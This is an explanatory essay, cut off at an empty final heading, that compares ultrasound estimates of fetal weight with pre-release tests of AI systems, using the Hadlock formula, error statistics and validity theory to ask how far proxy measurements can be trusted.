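# Ultrasound estimates of fetal weight and tests of AI systems before release: how far a proxy measurement can be trusted

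## What is being estimated, and what would make the estimate valid?

Estimated fetal weight is an unborn baby's weight as calculated by a formula from a few lengths on an ultrasound scan. Obstetricians use this figure late in pregnancy because they cannot weigh a fetus directly. It is a proxy, which is something measurable that people use in place of the quantity they want to know. The tests that developers of artificial intelligence run on a new system before releasing it are also proxies, for what the system will be able to do when other people use it and for the harm it may cause. One large difference is that the fetal estimate can be checked soon after the scan, when the baby is born and weighed.

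Suppose a woman without diabetes has a scan at 38 weeks and the formula gives 4,200 g. At that weight her obstetrician has to consider the risk of shoulder dystocia, a birth in which normal traction on the baby's head does not bring out the shoulders. It can cause permanent nerve damage or death. It happens in about 1 percent of vaginal births below 4,000 g and in 5 to 10 percent of those between 4,000 and 4,500 g, according to *Clinical Significance of Pregnancies with Macrosomia*. A planned caesarean is one way to avoid it, but CRICO, a Harvard-affiliated patient-safety body, says in its *Guideline23 Macrosomia* that doctors may consider one only if the estimate is at least 5,000 g, or 4,500 g if the mother has diabetes. CRICO also advises against inducing labour for size before 39 weeks, because early induction does not improve outcomes. So they decide to wait. Labour starts the next night,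 and the baby weighs 3,850 g, which is 350 g less than the estimate and in the range where the risk is about 1 percent.

That mistake caused an evening of worry. If the mother had been diabetic and the estimate had been 4,550 g, an error of the same size could have led to an operation for a baby well under the threshold.

### Why anyone wants the weight

The estimate strongly influences when and how a baby is born, according to *The accuracy of ultrasound estimation of fetal weight* (2018), a systematic review. For large babies, the worry is mostly the birth itself. CRICO lists vaginal tears and heavy bleeding as risks for the mother, and a broken collarbone or injury to the nerves that serve the arm as risks for the baby.

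The concern with small babies is stillbirth. Obstetricians call a baby small for gestational age when it is lighter than 90 percent of babies at the same stage of pregnancy, by a stated chart. *The Fetal Region-specific Optimized Growth Standard (FROGS)* compared five charts on one country's births and found that the stillbirth rate among small babies ranged from 8.5 to 20.3 per 1,000, depending on the chart. The rate was 1.5 per 1,000 among babies who were not small on any chart. Large babies also have a higher risk, but the increase is much smaller. Earlier US figures cited in *Improved estimation of the relationship between fetal growth and late stillbirth* put the adjusted risk ratio at 5.43 for small babies and 1.68 for large ones.

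Obstetricians estimate fetal weight because timely delivery is the only proven way to manage a fetus that is too small. But weight is itself a proxy for growth restriction, a potentially fatal condition in which a fetus fails to reach its own growth potential. NHS Scotland warns its staff that being small and being growth-restricted are distinct. Up to 70 percent of small fetuses are constitutionally small and growing normally, according to *A Service Evaluation of Antenatal Detection of Small-for-Gestational-Age Infants*. An obstetrician who knew a small fetus's exact weight would therefore still not know whether it was growth-restricted. Knowing the exact weight of a large fetus would leave similar uncertainty about shoulder dystocia, since most cases seem to occur without warning.

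Both missing a small baby and detecting one carry risks. *Perinatal outcomes after selective third‐trimester ultrasound screening for small‐for‐gestational age* compared small babies that the scan had missed with those it had detected. The missed babies were born almost two weeks later, and their odds of stillbirth were 18 percent higher, even though they were on average less severely small. However, they were less often ill after birth. Being less small and spending longer in the womb may both have helped.

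### Tests before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI system's capabilities or behaviour before its release to users. Many are sets of questions with known answers. Others are agent tasks, in which the system has to plan, use software tools and correct itself over many steps, much as it would in a real job. Evaluators also run trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the system; the difference is the system's uplift. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate these trials from capability evaluations because these trials treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect on people, as a drug trial does.

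Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports evaluations in seven areas, including cyberattack skills, refusal of harmful requests and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend). Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and also considered outside testers' findings when deciding to launch. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It made this judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards of the previous Fable model.

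Developers seldom choose only between releasing a model and withholding it. Test results also bear on who gets access and with what safeguards, much as an estimated fetal weight bears on the timing and manner of a birth. For example, Fable and Mythos are one model in two forms, and vetted organisations get the form with looser safeguards. Anthropic kept that arrangement for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

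Governments also test models when developers let them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, but it has no legal power to demand access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its position is fragile, since the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give it new models before release and reversed that request only in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers and offers its expertise instead.

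### Measuring the miss

The outcome against which people check a proxy is its criterion. For the fetal estimate the criterion is the weight on the scale, and researchers express the miss as a percentage of it:

percentage error = 100 × (estimate − birth weight) / birth weight

A positive error means the estimate was too high. For the baby described at the start, the error is 100 × (4,200 − 3,850) / 3,850, or about +9 percent. That baby is listed below as D, with four other invented babies.

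| Baby | Estimate (g) | Birth weight (g) | Error (g) | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,840 | 2,600 | +240 | +9.2 |
| B | 2,750 | 3,100 | −350 | −11.3 |
| C | 3,480 | 3,400 | +80 | +2.4 |
| D | 4,200 | 3,850 | +350 | +9.1 |
| E | 3,850 | 4,300 | −450 | −10.5 |

The average of the last column is −0.2 percent because the overestimates and underestimates almost cancel. A hospital that audited its scans by that figure alone would conclude that they were excellent, even though four of these five families were given an estimate that was wrong by 9 percent or more. The mean absolute error, which averages the size of the errors and ignores their signs, is 8.5 percent.

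Researchers therefore report two quantities. Systematic error, or bias, is the average amount by which estimates miss in one direction, here −0.2 percent. Random error is the scatter of individual estimates around that average, usually measured by the standard deviation of the percentage errors, here about 10 percent. *Comparison of sonographic fetal weight estimation formulas*, which ranks 21 formulas, combines the two as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a large error of either kind gives a formula a poor score. It also reports the share of estimates that fall within 10 percent of the birth weight. Three of the five estimates for the invented babies fall within that range, as did about 85 percent of those in *Factors Associated with the Accuracy of Sonographic Fetal Weight Estimation*, a 2026 study of 1,262 pregnancies.

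Overestimates and underestimates can also nearly cancel out in real data. In *Observer Influence with Other Variables on the Accuracy of Ultrasound Estimation*, the mean estimate was 3,371.6 g and the mean birth weight was 3,386.5 g, a difference of about 15 g. But the mean absolute error was 235 g, and 9.5 percent of the estimates were off by more than 500 g.

Even a criterion as simple as birth weight needs some care, because the fetus keeps growing after the scan. If birth comes days or weeks later, researchers can project the estimate forward by assuming that the baby keeps the same ratio to the median weight for its age. Using the formula in *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, a fetus of 4,200 g at 38 weeks should weigh about 4,460 g at 39 weeks. A comparison that ignored that week of growth would count the extra 260 g as scan error.

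The testing of people has used the same division of error for a century. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nearly all AI evaluations rely on this model without stating it, and that AI systems violate its assumptions. Question wording, the AI system's settings and the surrounding context can each shift a score in a consistent direction, so Jo and Wilson add a term to the equation for each. A longer test averages out the random error but does not remove these shifts.

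Researchers can calculate the bias of the fetal formula by subtracting the birth weight from the estimate. Bias is harder to calculate for a test of an AI system because there is usually no reference value for the system's "true" capability.

### What "valid" means

Psychologists have long faced that difficulty, since intelligence and anxiety can't be measured directly either. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, classified the ways of checking a test by what the tester can compare it with.

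When there is a criterion, an outcome that the test is meant to predict, the investigator gives the test, measures the outcome independently and computes the correlation between them. If the outcome comes later, the study concerns predictive validity, which is how well the test result forecasts that outcome. If both come at about the same time, Cronbach and Meehl call it concurrent validity. The test itself may be of no interest. In their example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something he does care about. Maternity staff likewise measure the length of a fetus's thigh bone to help estimate fetal weight.

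Sometimes a test samples the thing being estimated, as when a typist takes a typing test. Its validity then depends on whether the items fairly represent the whole range of tasks. Cronbach and Meehl call this content validity.

Sometimes no outcome or range of tasks fully defines what the tester wants to measure. The tester then has to consider construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic ambition. Deciding between these explanations requires more evidence, such as whether the scores also correlate with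 ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and whether they are unrelated to vocational aims.

As an estimate of weight, the fetal estimate can be validated against a clear criterion, the baby's weight at birth. AI tests vary in how well they can be validated. A set of programming tasks drawn from real projects is close to a work sample, but for a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, collecting the criterion data would be unethical. Anthropic's system card shows how the lack of a criterion can make a result hard to interpret. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to have become too easy to distinguish between levels of ability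 and partly because its targets were simulated people. Running the same test more times would not settle the question of validity, which is how well a simulated person's change of mind predicts a real voter's.

More runs would improve reliability, which is the consistency of repeated measurements. A reliable test can still be invalid. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article by Messick, describes a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. A poor reader who knows the subject will score low, and will presumably score low again next week. Scores can also come out too high, as when some pupils already know the passage in a comprehension test. Similarly, an AI model that met the test questions in its training data could get very stable but misleading scores. Messick calls such influences construct-irrelevant variance. He also describes construct underrepresentation,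 where a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the attribute.

Messick treats validity as a property of how a test's scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. This view fits obstetrics well, since an estimate of 4,200 g may be good enough to reassure a woman that her baby is not dangerously small but too rough to justify surgery. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden found this approach needlessly complicated. They consider a test valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores; correlations with other things are irrelevant.

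Their condition requires that the attribute exist and that it cause the measured values to vary. Fetal weight certainly exists, but it is not obvious that weight causes the lengths on the scan, since growth produces both. On a strict reading, the formula predicts weight from its correlates rather than measuring it. This matters little to obstetricians, because weighing the baby after birth shows how good the prediction was. The objection is more serious for "dangerous capability" or "honesty" in an AI model. An evaluator would have to show that there is one such attribute, that it is stable from one setting to the next, and that it causes the score to vary.

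A measurement can become trustworthy even if it was first checked against a poor criterion. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with human touch, a far worse instrument that it later replaced. AI tests might improve in the same way. But trust in the thermometer also came to rest on melting points that stayed the same when people measured them again, and eventually on a theory of heat. Jo and Wilson complain that AI evaluation mostly lacks an explicit theory of what it measures.

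Obstetricians have repeatedly compared ultrasound estimates of fetal weight with birth weight, so they know a good deal about how the estimates fail. This makes the estimates a useful comparison for AI testing, where such checks are scarcer. The analogy proves nothing by itself, and each parallel needs evidence from both fields. The question is which faults of the fetal estimates recur in tests of AI systems, and which of the safeguards obstetricians use against those faults are missing from AI testing.

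## How is a weight worked out from an ultrasound scan, and how close is it to the birth weight?

To estimate a fetus's weight, a sonographer takes three images: a slice across the head, one across the abdomen and a view along a thigh bone. Each image has to show certain landmarks, because a slice at the wrong level or angle gives the wrong size.

Hammami, Mazer Zumaeta and colleagues (2018), in *Ultrasonographic estimation of fetal weight*, describe how sonographers did this at two English hospitals. For the head, they found the level of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, and measured the skull from side to side and from front to back. For the abdomen, they looked for a slice that showed the stomach and had the umbilical vein in its front third, at the level of a junction of veins in the liver. They measured that slice in two directions as well. For the thigh bone, or femur,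 they put the calipers (a pair of markers on the screen) at the two ends of the bone's shaft. Each girth then follows from its two diameters:

circumference = π × (first diameter + second diameter) / 2

### The 1985 formula

The sonographer or the ultrasound machine puts these measurements into a formula. The usual ones come from Houston, where Hadlock, Harrist and colleagues (1985), in *Estimation of fetal weight with the use of head, body, and femur*, published this version:

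log₁₀(weight) = 1.326 − 0.00326 × AC × FL + 0.0107 × HC + 0.0438 × AC + 0.158 × FL

HC is head circumference, AC is abdominal circumference and FL is femur length, all in centimetres. The weight is in grams. Researchers still use these coefficients unchanged, for example in *Associations between prenatal per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) exposure and fetal growth*, a cohort study of persistent industrial chemicals.

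Take a fetus with a head of 34 cm, an abdomen of 35 cm and a femur of 7.3 cm.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.3260 |
| Abdomen and femur together | −0.00326 × 35 × 7.3 | −0.8329 |
| Head | 0.0107 × 34 | 0.3638 |
| Abdomen | 0.0438 × 35 | 1.5330 |
| Femur | 0.158 × 7.3 | 1.1534 |
| Sum | | 3.5433 |

Ten to the power 3.5433 is about 3,490, so the estimated fetal weight is 3,490 g.

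Because the formula gives the logarithm of the weight, adding a centimetre to a measurement raises the estimated weight by a percentage. An extra centimetre of abdomen adds 0.0438 − 0.00326 × 7.3, or 0.0200, to the logarithm. That multiplies the weight by 1.047 and brings it to about 3,660 g. An extra centimetre of head adds only 2.5 percent to the weight, and an extra millimetre of femur adds 1 percent. Proportional errors also matter most in the abdomen, where a 3 percent error changes the weight by 5 percent. The same error in the head or the femur changes it by a little over 2 percent.

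These coefficients come from regression rather than from anatomy. Regression is a statistical method that picks the numbers that best fit a set of known cases, here babies whom doctors had scanned and then weighed. Hadlock's group first fitted a formula to 167 fetuses. They knew that testing it on the same fetuses would overstate its accuracy, so they tried it on 109 new ones, mostly from white middle-class families and all scanned within a week of birth. The scatter of the errors hardly changed, from 7.6 to 7.4 percent, but the formula now overestimated weight by 2.3 percent on average. Hadlock and colleagues could not readily explain this, though they noted that less experienced doctors had done many of the new scans. They then pooled all 276 fetuses and fitted the formula again, which produced the coefficients above. They did not test this final version on a third group.

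They also gave an example of why the formula needs more than the head and abdomen measurements. One fetus had an abnormally small head after a viral infection. Its estimated weight was off by 47 percent from the birth weight with an older formula based on head width and abdomen, and by 7 percent with a formula that also used the femur.

### How close the estimates come

Hammami and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of such formulas among the studies discussed here. They used 5,163 single pregnancies in which the baby was born within two days of the scan, so growth after the scan could have little effect on the results. They searched the literature, found 70 formulas that other groups had published since 1964, and applied each one to the same measurements. Hadlock's three-measure formula from 1985 performed best. Its average error was +0.7 percent, its mean absolute error was 6.3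 percent, and 80 percent of its estimates fell within 10 percent of the birth weight.

One estimate in five was off by more than 10 percent. About 95 percent of the errors lay between 14.5 percent too low and 16 percent too high, so a baby estimated at 3,490 g could plausibly weigh anywhere from about 3,000 to 4,100 g.

Hammami's group also tried to improve on Hadlock's formula by fitting new ones to 3,000 of their pregnancies, more than ten times as many as Hadlock had. The best of the new three-measure formulas put 80.3 percent of the whole cohort within 10 percent of the birth weight, against 79.9 percent for Hadlock's. The group called this result "rather disappointing but impressive". The 0.4-point lead is suspect because they had fitted the new formula to more than half of the babies in the comparison.

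Their new formulas are useful for another reason. They fitted one for each combination of measurements, which shows how much each measurement contributes.

| Measurements in the new formula | Estimates within 10 percent of birth weight |
|---|---|
| Femur | 55.5% |
| Abdomen | 72.5% |
| Abdomen and femur | 77.2% |
| Head circumference and abdomen | 77.2% |
| Head circumference, abdomen and femur | 80.3% |
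| The same three and head width | 80.4% |
| The same four and gestational age | 79.0% |

Measuring the abdomen alone provides most of the accuracy. A second measurement adds about five percentage points and a third adds three. After that, accuracy stops improving, and neither more measurements of the same kind nor data from more babies raises it above 80 percent.

Accuracy also seems to have improved little since the early days of the method. *Ultrasonic measurement of fetal abdomen circumference in the estimation of fetal weight* (1975) reported on 140 fetuses born within 48 hours of the scan. At a predicted weight of 3 kg, 95 percent of the birth weights were within 450 g, or 15 percent, of the prediction. Hadlock's formula did about as well in the English cohort. The 1975 formula did a little worse when Hammami and colleagues applied it to the babies in their own study, with 95 percent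 of errors between −18 and +21 percent.

### Sources of the error

Caliper placement is one source of error. If the sonographer sets the calipers 3 mm too wide on both diameters of the abdomen, the girth comes out about 9 mm too large and the estimated weight of the fetus in the example rises by about 155 g. Dudley (2005), in *A systematic review of the ultrasound estimation of fetal weight*, attributed much of the inaccuracy to differences between observers and between one observer's repeated measurements. He suggested averaging several measurements. Averaging three independent measurements would cut the random part of the caliper error by about 40 percent, but it would not correct an error that the sonographer makes every time.

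Some fetuses are also harder to measure than others. *The accuracy of ultrasound estimation of fetal weight* lists late pregnancy, inexperienced operators, and a lack of training and audit as difficulties. When there is little amniotic fluid, the fetus lies against the wall of the womb and the edge of its abdomen is hard to see. In *Factors Associated with the Accuracy of Sonographic Fetal Weight Estimation*, a study of births at one Vietnamese hospital, only 17 of the 29 estimates made with Hadlock's three-measure formula in such pregnancies came within 10 percent of the birth weight.

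It is less clear how much experience helps. *Accuracy of immediate antepartum ultrasound estimated fetal weight and its impact* (Stubert, Peschel and colleagues, 2018) compared trainee doctors with specialists at a German hospital. Specialists got 75.6 percent of their estimates within 10 percent of the birth weight, and trainees 69.1 percent. With 492 women in the study, that gap could be due to chance, although it was clear among the heaviest babies. Practice may matter more than formal rank, since technicians estimated weight better than physicians at the same institute in *The accuracy of sonographic assessment for fetal weight* (2019).

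A second source of error is that the formula's coefficients were derived from measurements of other babies. Hadlock and colleagues warned that a different population, or even a subtle difference in technique, could require different coefficients. The English sonographers measured the head from the outer edge of the skull on one side to the inner edge on the other, while the Vietnamese sonographers traced the head circumference along the outer border. If using the outer border makes each diameter 2 mm longer, the estimated weight of the same baby rises by about 1.6 percent.

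A formula can be less accurate for babies unlike those it was derived from. One derived from babies in Pakistan overestimated the weights of the English babies by 48 percent on average, and only 3 percent of its estimates were within 10 percent of the birth weight. A misprint may partly explain this, since Hammami and colleagues had already excluded three formulas with average errors above 50 percent because they suspected misprints. Twins are a less extreme example. In *Accuracy of ultrasound estimation of fetal weight in twin pregnancy*, the best of 63 formulas was again one of Hadlock's, but only 69 percent of its estimates were within 10 percent of the birth weight.

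Ethnic differences are often given as a reason for local formulas. *Fetal Birth Weight Prediction in the Third Trimester*, a study from China, argues that most formulas come from western populations and are biased for Chinese fetuses. The Vietnamese results suggest that ethnic differences matter less than expected, at least in Vietnam. Hadlock's formulas gave estimates within 10 percent of the birth weight for 84 to 86 percent of those babies, a better result than in the English cohort.

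The baby's build can also make the estimate less accurate. Two fetuses with the same head, abdomen and femur measurements can differ in weight because one has fatter limbs or more muscle, and fat weighs less than the same volume of muscle. This is a known problem in diabetic pregnancies, where the fetus carries more fat under the skin than its weight would suggest. Formulas that include a measurement of abdominal fat have done better than Hadlock's in that group, according to research cited by the Vietnamese study. Other researchers have tried to account for soft tissue with three-dimensional scans. *Prospective validation of fetal weight estimation using fractional limb volume* (2013), for instance, used scans of 164 women taken within four days of delivery to include the volume of part of the fetus's arm or thigh in the formula.

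In the Vietnamese cohort, the Shinozuka formula did no better than Hadlock's formulas, even though it is based on physical volume, which might be expected to avoid the problem of borrowed coefficients. It treats the head as a volume that grows with the cube of its width, and the trunk as one that grows with the square of the abdominal measurement multiplied by the femur length. Cubing a measurement also magnifies its error, so a 5 percent error in head width becomes an error of almost 16 percent in the head's estimated volume.

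Stubert and colleagues describe an experiment by Kehl's group that comes close to showing how much error would remain if nobody had to measure through the mother's abdomen. The group measured the head, abdomen and thigh of 419 newborns directly, fitted the best formula they could, and checked it on another 209. They concluded that a good ultrasound formula should put 80 percent of estimates within 10 percent of the birth weight, with a scatter of about 7 percent and no systematic error. The two very experienced Vietnamese sonographers reached almost exactly that scatter, 7.05 percent, with one of Hadlock's formulas.

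This suggests that the choice of measurements produces a scatter of roughly 7 percent, and that unskilled measuring adds to it. Dudley's complaint about observers may therefore be right for an ordinary clinic, even if better training would leave most of the error in place. The evidence is not conclusive, because measuring a newborn by hand has errors of its own.

The last source of error is growth between the scan and the birth. A fetus near term gains about 0.8 percent of its weight a day. Over a few days, this growth shifts the average error but barely changes the scatter. When the Vietnamese researchers corrected for it, the average error of one formula moved from −0.4 to +0.6 percent, while its mean absolute error stayed at 5.4 to 5.5 percent.

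Scatter increases surprisingly little over longer gaps between scan and birth, even though fetuses grow at different rates. *Fetal Weight Extrapolation following a Third-Trimester Ultrasound Examination* pools studies in which women had a scan at 34 to 36 weeks and researchers projected the estimate forward to the day of birth using its ratio to the median weight. The mean absolute error was 8.0 percent in the four studies that reported it, though the four differ a good deal from each other. Hammami and colleagues found an error of 6.3 percent when birth came within two days of the scan, so a gap of several weeks seems to have added less than two percentage points to the error already present on the day of the scan.

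### Why another large study found 72 percent

Dittkrist, Vetterlein and colleagues (2022), in *Percent error of ultrasound examination to estimate fetal weight at term*, studied 11,049 births at term in three large German perinatal centres. They accepted any scan from the last 14 days before delivery, and the average gap between scan and delivery was four days. The estimate was within 10 percent of the birth weight in 71.6 percent of cases, compared with 79.9 percent in the English cohort. Estimates were much more often too low than too high, with 20 percent falling more than 10 percent below the birth weight and 8.5 percent more than 10 percent above it.

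Part of this eight-point gap comes from the choice of formula. The German doctors used Hadlock's four-measure formula, which includes head width. With that formula, the estimates for 77.7 percent of the English babies were within 10 percent of their birth weight, so using the same formula for both groups leaves six points to explain.

The interval between scan and birth explains some of the rest. By the German paper's counts, 74 percent of the estimates from the last week before birth came within 10 percent, but only 62 percent of those from the week before that did. (The paper's text gives the miss rate of the older scans as 27.7 percent, but that is the share of all misses that came from older scans. The miss rate was 38 percent.) The average error was −1.4 percent for the recent scans and −6.3 percent for the older ones, and a week of growth would produce roughly that five-point difference.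 Leaving out the older scans raises the German figure from 71.6 to 74 percent and cuts the gap to less than four points.

The remaining difference could come from the operators or the population, and the two effects can't be fully separated. The operators are the more likely explanation, because the mix of sizes should have favoured the German doctors. Very small babies are harder to estimate to within 10 percent, and 22 percent of babies in the English cohort weighed less than 2,500 g, compared with 2.5 percent in Germany. Trainees beyond their third year did most of the German scans, and senior colleagues rechecked the extreme estimates. The English scans were also routine work, done by 419 different people, but all of them held a certificate in fetal scanning. The Vietnamese sonographers each had more than 20 years of experience and got the best results. Some of the German misses must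 also be due to growth in the few days between scan and birth, even when the scan was in the last week.

Other results fall in between. A Swedish series of 31,521 pregnancies, which the Vietnamese study cites, had 76 percent within 10 percent.

Recalibrating the formula so that the average error is zero would help very little at a hospital with results like the German ones. The errors there averaged −2.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.1 percent. If they followed a normal curve, removing the bias completely would raise the share of estimates within 10 percent of the birth weight from about 71 percent to about 73 percent. Even with no bias, the standard deviation would have to fall to 7.8 percent for that share to reach 80 percent, and to about 6 percent for it to reach 90 percent, which is below what Kehl's group expected of a good formula.

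### Why a high correlation proves little

Hammami and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between the estimates and the birth weights, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line. In the cohort of Stubert and colleagues, women in early labour, the correlation was only 0.78. The accuracy of the two sets of scans differed much less, with 80 percent of the English estimates and 72 percent of those in Stubert's cohort falling within 10 percent of the birth weight.

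The correlation depends on how much the babies' weights vary. The English babies ranged from an extremely premature baby of 440 g to one of 5,688 g, and almost any method can tell those two apart. Stubert and colleagues included only uncomplicated pregnancies at term, so the weights in their study varied much less, with a standard deviation of 485 g.

For an estimate that is calibrated, meaning that babies with the same estimate weigh that much on average, the relation is simple:

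r² = 1 − (standard deviation of the errors)² / (standard deviation of the birth weights)²

The errors in the German study had a standard deviation of 313 g. The equation gives an r² of 1 − 313²/485², or 0.58, and a correlation of 0.76, close to the 0.78 that Stubert and colleagues observed. If the same scanners, with the same errors in grams, examined a group that included many premature babies and whose weights had a standard deviation of 900 g, the correlation would rise to 0.94, even though the estimates would be no more accurate.

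*Development of Novel Prenatal Prediction Models for Birth-Weight Estimation*, a small recent study, shows the same thing with real babies. One operator scanned 94 women in the 24 hours before a planned caesarean. The mean absolute error of Hadlock's estimate was 181 g, which is less than 6 percent of the average birth weight and at least as good as in the English cohort. The correlation was only 0.83 because the babies' weights varied little, with a standard deviation of 360 g.

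The babies in the study by Stubert and colleagues weighed 3,528 g on average. If their weights followed a normal curve, guessing 3,528 g for every baby without a scan would have been within 10 percent of the birth weight about 54 percent of the time. The scan raised that to 72 percent. In this narrow group, then, the scan helped, but much less than you would expect from either the 72 percent or the correlation of 0.78 alone.

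Correlation also fails to detect bias. A formula that overestimated every baby's weight by exactly 20 percent would have a correlation of 1 with birth weight.

### Does machine learning remove the limit?

A regression formula has a handful of coefficients and a fixed form chosen in advance. If that fixed form were the problem, machine learning should help a lot, because it can fit much more complicated relations.

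Dor, Ashwal and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning versus traditional formulas for fetal weight estimation*, tested several kinds of machine learning model on 9,674 pregnancies with a scan in the last seven days before delivery. The models used the ultrasound measurements and facts about the mother. The two best, both of which combine many small decision trees, had an average error of about 6.5 percent, or 190 g, which was lower than that of Hadlock's formula. The improvement was mostly among babies of normal size, who least needed a better estimate. The two models were only marginally better than the formula, or no better, at picking out babies in the lowest and highest percentiles, and in some of those groups the formula identified slightly more of them.

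Mikołaj, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting abnormal fetal growth using deep learning*, got a more encouraging result by training a neural network on the ultrasound pictures themselves, using 433,096 images from 17 Danish hospitals. They first erased the caliper marks so that the network could not pick up the doctors' measurements. At the same rate of false alarms, the network detected 70 percent of the small babies, against 58 percent for Hadlock's formula, and 55 percent of the large ones, against 41 percent. Its mean error was 6.7 percent, against 7.8 percent for the formula.

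In their editorial *Does Artificial Thought Have a Ceiling?*, Degany and Ben Shitrit (2026) compared these two studies and suggested some reasons for the difference. Dor and colleagues had data on far fewer pregnancies, and perhaps too few very small and very large babies for their models to learn from. They also trained their models to predict weight, and training a model to reduce its average error will fit it mainly to the normal range, where most babies are.

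The inputs deserve at least as much attention as the calculation. Dor and colleagues gave their models the same lengths and girths that Hadlock's formula uses, and a better calculation cannot account for fat or muscle that nobody measured. The Danish network was given whole images. Two specialists examined which parts of the images had influenced its estimates and identified skin thickness, the texture of the liver, the folds of the brain and the soft tissue of the thigh. If these features carry the extra information, accuracy is limited by the three measurements rather than by the formula. But the Danish study also included many more pregnancies, and neither study separates the effect of using images from the effect of the larger sample.

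OC Academy, summarizing a study of 21,743 pregnancies, reports that machine learning and ordinary logistic regression predicted large babies equally well from a scan at 35 to 37 weeks. This fits the view that flexible models gain little when the inputs stay the same.

*Machine learning-based prediction of large-for-gestational-age neonates* (2025) seems to contradict it. In 3,871 diabetic pregnancies, the model ranked a random large baby above a random baby who wasn't large 89 percent of the time, against 82 percent for Hadlock's formula. But one of the model's most influential inputs was the gestational age at delivery, which nobody knows when the scan is done unless the delivery date is already fixed, so some of its advantage may not be available in practice.

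The Danish result also needs some caution. Many of the test scans took place weeks before birth, at 34 weeks of pregnancy on average, so there was no measured weight to compare them with. Mikołaj and colleagues used the birth weight and a growth curve to calculate what the fetus should have weighed on the day of the scan, so they were comparing the results with another estimate. They had also trained the network on weights calculated in the same way, while Hadlock's formula had not been fitted to such weights. The network kept its lead of about one point when they switched to two other growth curves, which is reassuring, but all three sets of calculated weights start from the same birth weights.

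The scans closest to birth give the cleanest comparison. From 37 weeks on, the mean error was 5.6 percent for the network and 6.9 percent for Hadlock's formula. The two experienced sonographers in Vietnam, who scanned within three days of birth, had an error of 5.4 percent using a Hadlock formula from the 1980s.

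## Why do the errors grow for very small and very large babies?

The German scans came within 10 percent of the birth weight for about seven babies in ten, but that share depends heavily on the baby's size. Dittkrist and colleagues found that it was 80 percent for babies of 3,000 to 3,249 g and only 36 percent for babies of 4,500 g or more. The errors also change direction as the babies get heavier.

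| Birth weight (g) | Babies | Mean error (%) | Standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,500 | 278 | +5.1 | 11.0 |
| 2,500–2,749 | 519 | +3.9 | 10.3 |
| 2,750–2,999 | 1,054 | +2.4 | 9.1 |
| 3,000–3,249 | 1,883 | +0.3 | 8.5 |
| 3,250–3,499 | 2,346 | −1.6 | 8.2 |
| 3,500–3,749 | 2,027 | −3.8 | 7.8 |
| 3,750–3,999 | 1,548 | −6.2 | 7.6 |
| 4,000–4,249 | 830 | −7.3 | 7.7 |
| 4,250–4,499 | 355 | −9.6 | 7.5 |
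| 4,500 and over | 209 | −12.4 | 8.0 |

The mean over all the births is −2.39 percent. (The paper's abstract drops the minus sign, which turns a general underestimate into an overestimate.)

Even a faultless formula would overestimate the lightest babies and underestimate the heaviest, though faults in the formula may well explain some of the errors at both ends.

### Looking back from the birth weight

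Suppose that 200 babies have an estimate of 4,000 g and 20 have an estimate of 4,600 g. In each group, half the babies turn out 300 g heavier than the estimate and half 300 g lighter, so both estimates are right on average. Of the 110 babies who weigh 4,300 g at birth, 100 had an estimate of 4,000 g and 10 had an estimate of 4,600 g. Their average estimate is about 4,055 g, which is 245 g too low.

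Ultrasound tends to underestimate very large babies because very high estimates are rare. Most babies who weighed 4,300 g at birth had more ordinary measurements, which implied a lower weight. Statisticians call this effect regression toward the mean.

The general version takes a few lines. Let W be the birth weight and E the estimate. If the estimate is calibrated, then W = E + u, where the error u averages zero at every value of E. That makes u uncorrelated with E, so the covariance of E and W is simply the variance of E. The slope of the best-fitting line for the estimate against the birth weight is then

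slope = cov(E, W) / var(W) = var(E) / var(W) = r²

where r is the correlation between estimate and birth weight. Any error at all makes r² less than 1. If r is 0.77, a baby 1,000 g above the average weight gets, on average, an estimate only about 600 g above it. Nothing in the derivation is specific to babies, so it also applies to a noisy test of AI systems.

Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, use fetal weight as an example of a misleading graph. A study of three-dimensional ultrasound had plotted the percentage error against the birth weight, and the points sloped downward, much as in the German table. Bland and Altman saw no such tendency in a plain plot of estimates against birth weights. *Comparing methods of measurement* (1995), also by Bland and Altman, had shown that plotting the error against the standard measurement usually gives a downward slope, even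 when the two methods agree equally well at every size. Plotting it against the new measurement usually gives an upward slope. They advise plotting the error against the average of the two measurements.

Their explanation relies on both measurements having errors, but a scale has hardly any. The estimates of heavy babies really are too low on average, but this alone doesn't show that the formula is bad.

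### Looking forward from the estimate

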